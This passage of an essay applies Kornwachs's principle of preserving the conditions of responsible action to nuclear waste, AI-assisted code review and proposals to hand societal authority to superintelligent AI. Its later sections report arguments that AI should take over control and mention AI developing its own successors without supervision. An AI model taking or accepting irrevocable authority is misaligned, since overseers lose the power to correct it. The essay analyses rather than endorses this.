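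Christoph Hubig, whose provisional morality influenced the VDI's code, distinguishes option values from legacy values. People preserve option values when they keep a range of future actions open, and legacy values when they protect what allows someone to become capable of choosing, such as an upbringing, a tradition and stable social ties. For example, a dam may give a region cheap power and many new options while breaking up the villages where its people learned what they wanted from life. Kornwachs's conditions describe an adult who can already choose. Hubig would also protect the process that forms such adults, although a legacy may include customs that leave some of them little choice.

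### Uncertain forecasts and Ropohl's objection

Jonas and Kornwachs both say that people who use powerful technology have a duty to know what it may do. Jonas stated this duty decades before Kornwachs's 2004 paper. He added that knowledge of effects will always lag behind the technical knowledge that gives people their power, so he treats ignorance as a reason for restraint. Kornwachs accepts that this gap exists, but he mainly asks engineers to explore what they do not yet know.

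Suppose engineers want to release a self-spreading gene that makes malaria mosquitoes infertile. Nine forecasts predict the end of malaria, but a tenth predicts that the gene will pass to pollinating insects and ruin the world's food supply. If the tenth forecast is serious, Jonas's rule forbids the release, because no benefit entitles anyone to gamble with humanity. Kornwachs would have the engineers study how the gene spreads, sketch several scenarios, and tell the people affected what they found. He does not say which finding should make them stop. He asks, but does not answer, whether people should support a moratorium when they cannot rule out harm to the ecological basis of human life.

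Kornwachs also warns that voicing fears in public debates about technology can create an anxious mood, in which people may suspect unacceptable effects more often. He does not mention Jonas here, but the warning plainly applies to anyone who recommends fear as a method. Jonas could reply that a false alarm does less harm than extinction. That is true of the mosquitoes, but it does not help when both acting and not acting could lead to disaster. If one forecast is that cooling the planet artificially will end in global war, and another is that warming will end civilization without it, people cannot give priority to "the bad forecast", because both are bad.

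Günter Ropohl, a German engineer and philosopher, criticized Jonas's approach to risk in *Das Risiko im Prinzip Verantwortung* (1994). Kornwachs cites it on the question of whether anyone can "moralize" probabilities, and counts Ropohl among those who think this impossible. Moralizing probabilities is difficult because a norm such as "you should not kill" applies to killing, while a risky action may kill nobody. If the norm forbade every action with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death, people could hardly drive. If it permits some risks, somebody has to decide which ones, because the norm does not set a limit.

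Jonas avoids drawing the line by disregarding probability when everything is at stake. But he then needs a way to separate serious forecasts from fantasies, since otherwise anyone could stop any technology by imagining that it might end the world. Separating them requires considering probability again, because a forecast with almost no chance of coming true is hardly serious.

Kornwachs avoids only part of the objection. He can require research, disclosure and liability at any level of risk, without setting a threshold. But engineers who have met these duties still have to decide whether to build. In the chapter for Maring, he doubts that people can judge probabilities morally, because they usually use them to measure how little they know about possible errors. He offers no substitute for a threshold, so he leaves the decision to the engineers' own values and to discussion.

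### Two test cases

A world government could guarantee human survival by removing choice. It could assign everyone a job, a diet and a number of children, keep them content with drugs, and let nobody question it. Under Kornwachs's principle this government would be wrong, because its citizens would have no real options, no clear minds and no authority that could hold their rulers to account.

Jonas's verdict depends on the word "genuine". In 1973 he objects to giving schoolchildren drugs to make them learn and to pacifying aggressive people with electrodes, and warns of a road "from responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems". He would surely not call life under this government genuine human life. But if the rulers used police instead of drugs, people would keep the capacity for responsibility and only be prevented from using it. Jonas writes that humanity ought to continue even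 if immorality permanently outweighs morality, and in 1979 he considers whether an authoritarian state might be better than a democracy at imposing necessary sacrifices. If extinction were the only alternative, he would probably accept the police state, since people who survive it may one day be free again. Under Kornwachs's principle the police state is wrong, but it is unclear whether it would still be wrong if the only alternative were extinction, which would also destroy every condition of responsible action.

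The other case threatens the survival of only a few patients. An engineer discovers that her company's insulin pumps occasionally fail. If she stays silent, some patients may die. If she goes public, the company will collapse, and other patients will lose the only pump they can use. She finds both options morally unacceptable. Her managers helped create this situation by buying the only competitor and closing the office that handled safety complaints.

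Jonas's imperative does not apply to her, since humanity will continue whatever she does. He leaves such cases to the older rules of justice, charity and honesty, which he thinks still hold between people who deal with one another directly. Kant would deny that she has two conflicting duties and would ask which reason for acting is stronger. Kornwachs would blame the managers, who could have foreseen that they were leaving her without an acceptable choice. He could also tell the company to reopen the office and help a second supplier enter the market, but none of this settles what she should do tonight.

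In the pump example, the managers violate Kornwachs's principle without endangering humanity, so Jonas's imperative does not imply the principle. The principle does not imply the imperative either. Suppose everyone alive freely decided to have no children, and machines looked after the last of them in old age. Each person could keep the conditions of responsible action for as long as anyone can. Jonas would still condemn the decision because it would leave a world without people. Kornwachs could condemn it only by counting people who will never exist among "all individuals involved".

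## Applying the principle to nuclear waste and advanced automation

Kornwachs applied the principle of preserving conditions most directly to nuclear waste. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for so long that *Intergenerational Ethical Issues and Communication Related to High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories*, a review of the Swedish and Finnish disposal plans, considers a period of 100,000 years. Kornwachs doubts that anyone can reliably predict how the rock around a deposit will behave over even 2,000 years.

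### What buried waste does to later people

Suppose that three thousand years from now, a crew drills for geothermal heat above a repository that nobody remembers. The drill breaks a canister, and contaminated water reaches a town. The townspeople cannot fairly blame the crew, who did not know about the danger, and no court can punish the people who buried the waste, because they died millennia ago. Only one of the six conditions of responsible action still holds, which is that the crew had other options. They could have drilled elsewhere, but that option was of little use to them because they knew of no reason to take it.

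Knowing about the repository repairs part of this damage, because a crew can then avoid it, or accept the risk and answer for the result. But the people who could have been sued are still gone. Taken strictly, the principle therefore counts against producing such waste at all. Kornwachs does not draw this conclusion, but asks what people owe their successors now that the waste exists.

Kornwachs had worked on this question since at least 1996, when he and Berndes went to a conference in Las Vegas to present an ethical analysis of passing on knowledge about repositories. His answer is one of the norms in his 2004 paper, which requires engineers to give later generations understandable information about the long-term effects of the technologies they use or plan.

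### The Verdun lecture

In September 2014 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, held a conference in Verdun, France, on preserving the memory of radioactive waste. Kornwachs gave one of the opening lectures. His abstract in the agency's *Radioactive Waste Management and Constructing Memory for Future Generations* (2015) states the principle in a footnote. He concludes from it that people today should not lead later generations into dilemmas in which they can no longer act responsibly. "The least we can do is to keep them informed effectively," he writes.

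Kornwachs says that no known technology can preserve written or electronic information for 4,000 years. He also distinguishes information from knowledge, which people gain only when they understand the information and connect it with what they already know. A steel plate listing isotopes and their activity might survive, but it would mean nothing to readers who had never learned about radioactivity. Later generations will need some physics and practical training, so he relies on institutions such as universities, academies and libraries to teach them. Each generation must also convince the next that the task matters.

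Kornwachs compares this chain to an induction, a proof in which each step secures the next. This offers a way around the problem of the time horizon, because each generation can answer to its immediate successors even though nobody can answer to people 100,000 years away. But the chain can break. If handovers took place every thirty years and each had a 99 percent chance of success, the chance of an unbroken chain would be about one in four after 4,000 years and practically zero after 100,000. Fabrice Boissier of Andra, the French waste agency, told the conference that people should also make it easier to recover knowledge after a gap.

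The Nuclear Energy Agency's program had moved toward Kornwachs's position before he spoke. In the 1980s, specialists wanted to preserve memory only to deter people from digging. By 2014 the agency wanted future generations to be able to make informed decisions about the waste. It recommends several overlapping methods, including archives, markers at the site and a short file for non-specialists. In 2019 it published a "toolbox" of techniques, and its Expert Group on Awareness Preservation now continues the work. The agency's *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025) records the group's 2022 workshop in Belgium, where participants were still discussing why to preserve awareness, what to preserve and who should be involved.

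### Sealing a repository or keeping it open

Kornwachs also told the Verdun audience that "bury it and forget it" was not a reasonable option. He wanted all sites kept reversible so that later people could use better technology. SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company, similarly argues for preserving knowledge because later people may want to repair a repository or use the spent fuel as a resource.

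Most waste agencies, however, plan repositories that will stay safe without anyone's help. The Oeko-Institut's *Making the final disposal of radioactive waste safe and transparent* (2020) holds that no alternative to final disposal deep underground is safe and ethical in the long term. An open repository needs guards, pumps and money. If a war drives the staff away, water can enter through the shafts, and so can people looking for plutonium. Those who inherit an open site can still decide what to do with the waste, but they also have to look after it, which they never agreed to and may be unable to do.

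The principle permits a sealed repository if later people know what it contains and could dig the waste out with great effort, since it does not require keeping every option open. Kornwachs's demand for reversible sites goes further than his principle, unless he counts such difficult recovery as reversibility. Germany has chosen such a compromise. Its site-selection law requires that operators be able to retrieve the waste until they close the repository, and that recovery remain possible for 500 years afterwards. *The ENTRIA Project* describes German research that compares final disposal without provision for retrieval to disposal with monitoring and retrieval.

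Knowledge of the waste can also cause harm. At Verdun, one discussion group asked whether a marker might tempt people to dig, much as a pyramid tempts grave robbers. Some participants replied that people who can dig that deep can probably also measure radioactivity. If they are right, accidental intrusion is unlikely, and the better reason to keep records is to let people make decisions about the waste.

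### When giving up a technology also does harm

In Kornwachs's dilemma about nuclear power, both running the reactors and closing them may do harm. Other technologies raise dilemmas with the same structure. The harm from giving up a technology depends on how much people have come to rely on it and what they could use instead.

A country that depends on nuclear power can phase it out, given time. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, more than two decades after the government and the power companies first agreed on a phase-out. The economy was weak, for several reasons, but it did not break down as some had predicted. An overnight closure in 2000 would have been far more dangerous. This supports Kornwachs's advice to avoid dilemmas in advance, although closing reactors does not remove the waste they have already produced.

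### Systems that nobody can unplug

Kornwachs sees a similar dependence in computer networks. In the 2004 paper he complains that people installed large systems without any way to shut them down. His examples are the World Wide Web, the warning systems for space and flight control, and the electronic exchange of capital. Engineers could physically disconnect a payment network, but if wages and food deliveries depend on it, nobody could bear the consequences.

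He makes this remark while discussing a moratorium, under which people would wait to use a possibly dangerous technology until they knew more about its side effects. The idea came too late for these systems. He also asks whether people should slow technological development when change comes faster than they can cope with, but he does not answer. A pause in which nobody learns anything only postpones the problem. The principle suggests that a pause is worthwhile if people use it to restore a missing condition of responsible action, for instance by writing a liability rule or developing a safety test.

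Kornwachs does not discuss artificial intelligence in the 2004 paper, and it is unclear whether he later applied the principle to AI or robots. The following application to two current cases is therefore not his.

Both cases involve what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Catrin Misselhorn, a German philosopher of technology, argues that people can delegate decisions to autonomous machines, but the machines cannot take responsibility because they lack free will and intention, among other things. The programmer may not have foreseen what the machine would do, and the user may not have controlled it, so neither is fully responsible and, in Kornwachs's terms, the subject of responsibility is missing.

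### Code that people no longer check

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within twelve months. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare how much each person's output changed once they began using it with the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same.

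The company reached its goal after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, although the researchers' main estimate of the increase associated with AI use is smaller, about 1.5 times. People could not check the code this quickly. Total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

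| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI program reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers could still reject a change they had not understood, but they had less time to understand each one. Many approved changes without comment, leaving no sign that anyone had read the code, though someone may have. This weakens the condition that there be a conscious agent. The object of responsibility also becomes unclear when one AI program writes a change, another reviews it and a person clicks "approve". If the change later brings down a customer's system, the company can punish the person who clicked, but this would be unfair if nobody could have read that much code.

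Under the pragmatic syllogism, the chief technology officer is a better candidate for responsibility than an overloaded reviewer. Kornwachs holds people responsible for their goals as well as their actions. The officer chose the goal, B, of doubling the number of merged pull requests, and chose a measure that did not reflect the loss of human review.

None of this shows that the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and among changes by the same author in the same month, people were about as likely to review AI-written ones as the rest. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that their measures miss many defects and barely capture how easy the code will be to maintain. They also studied only one company, where conditions for using AI were unusually good.

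Evidence from public projects is mixed too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI software openly. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. This suggests that the gap had more to do with who submitted the changes than with the use of AI.

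Requiring a person to read every line of code would also be wrong. Programmers have long answered for their programs even though hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that compilers produce from their code. Kornwachs allows engineers to follow a rule without knowing why it works, provided they check that it does. Thorough testing might meet this duty better than a tired reviewer. Kornwachs and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer examine. That would restore a clear object of responsibility, because whoever exempted a change from review could answer for the exemption.

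### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

Companies that build AI also use it to write their own code. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). The dispute in the headline was about delegating much more to AI than coding.

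On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people), and that in many cases it should. They argued that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

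Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) reported that he distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that companies may need to slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops its own successors without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

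Under the principle, the most important question is whether people can revoke the delegation. A delegation is revocable if the people affected can notice that it is going wrong and end it with losses they can bear, without relying on the system to allow it. The table compares the two kinds of delegation at their extremes.

| Condition | Revocable delegation | Irrevocable delegation |
|---|---|---|
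| Real options | people can change the system or do without it | people must accept its decisions |
| Free and conscious agent | supervisors understand enough to judge results | understanding no longer changes anything |
| Object | a task with limits | whatever the system does from then on |
| Instance | a court, a regulator or the voters | nobody with power over the system |
| Sanctions | damages for victims, withdrawal of the system | none that anyone could enforce |
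| Time horizon | until the next review | all later generations |

Irrevocably handing government over to an AI violates the principle even if the AI governs well and everyone alive agrees to it, because later people, who never agreed, would be unable to decide otherwise. A driverless taxi service need not violate the principle, because a city can suspend the service after a crash and a court can make the operator pay.

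Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task captures much of this difference, but a delegated task can also become impossible to take back. Imagine a hospital that lets an AI system set drug doses. At first, pharmacists check a sample of the doses and could take over within an hour. After ten years without mistakes, the hospital has let most of them go, and the rest have never calculated a dose themselves. Nobody decided to make the delegation permanent, and the board may still cancel the contract, but patients would die if it did. If the same thing happened in banks, courts and power grids, people could lose control of society without handing over its government.

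The belief that a handover is coming anyway makes this more likely. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls this belief a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule humanity permanently but saw no other option. Kornwachs's criticism of people who believe in automatic progress applies here too, because the employee treats as fate something that he and his colleagues are helping to build and remain responsible for.

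### The costs of withholding automation

Automation can also give people more options. At the company in the code study, managers' output rose the most when they adopted AI, by about 86 percent, probably because many who had written little code could now contribute. AI can also help people who check code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 79 percent used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. A driverless car would let a blind person travel alone.

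Withholding automation can lead to avoidable deaths. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports Amodei as saying that giving AI more agency in some tasks "will save a lot of lives". Crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. If driverless cars halved that number, a ban would result in 20,000 avoidable deaths a year. A government would then have a strong reason to allow driverless cars, and perhaps to promote them, if the principle is read as giving priority to keeping everyone able to act.

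This argument supports delegating the driving, but not giving up the power to recall the cars. A defender of a permanent handover would have to show that the power to take back control is itself the danger, for example because a frightened public might switch off a system that prevents pandemics. That could happen, but people who cannot overrule the system also cannot correct its designers' mistakes, so they would have to be confident that it contains no serious ones for as long as it is in control. With a revocable system, they can get most of the benefit without needing that much confidence.

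Competition makes the choice harder. According to Mills, Amodei has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. This dilemma has the same structure as the nuclear one, since a government risks losing control if it deploys the weapons and risks defeat if it doesn't. The principle offers little help to a government that already faces this choice with an enemy at its border. It does give governments a reason to negotiate limits earlier, while they can all still do without such weapons.
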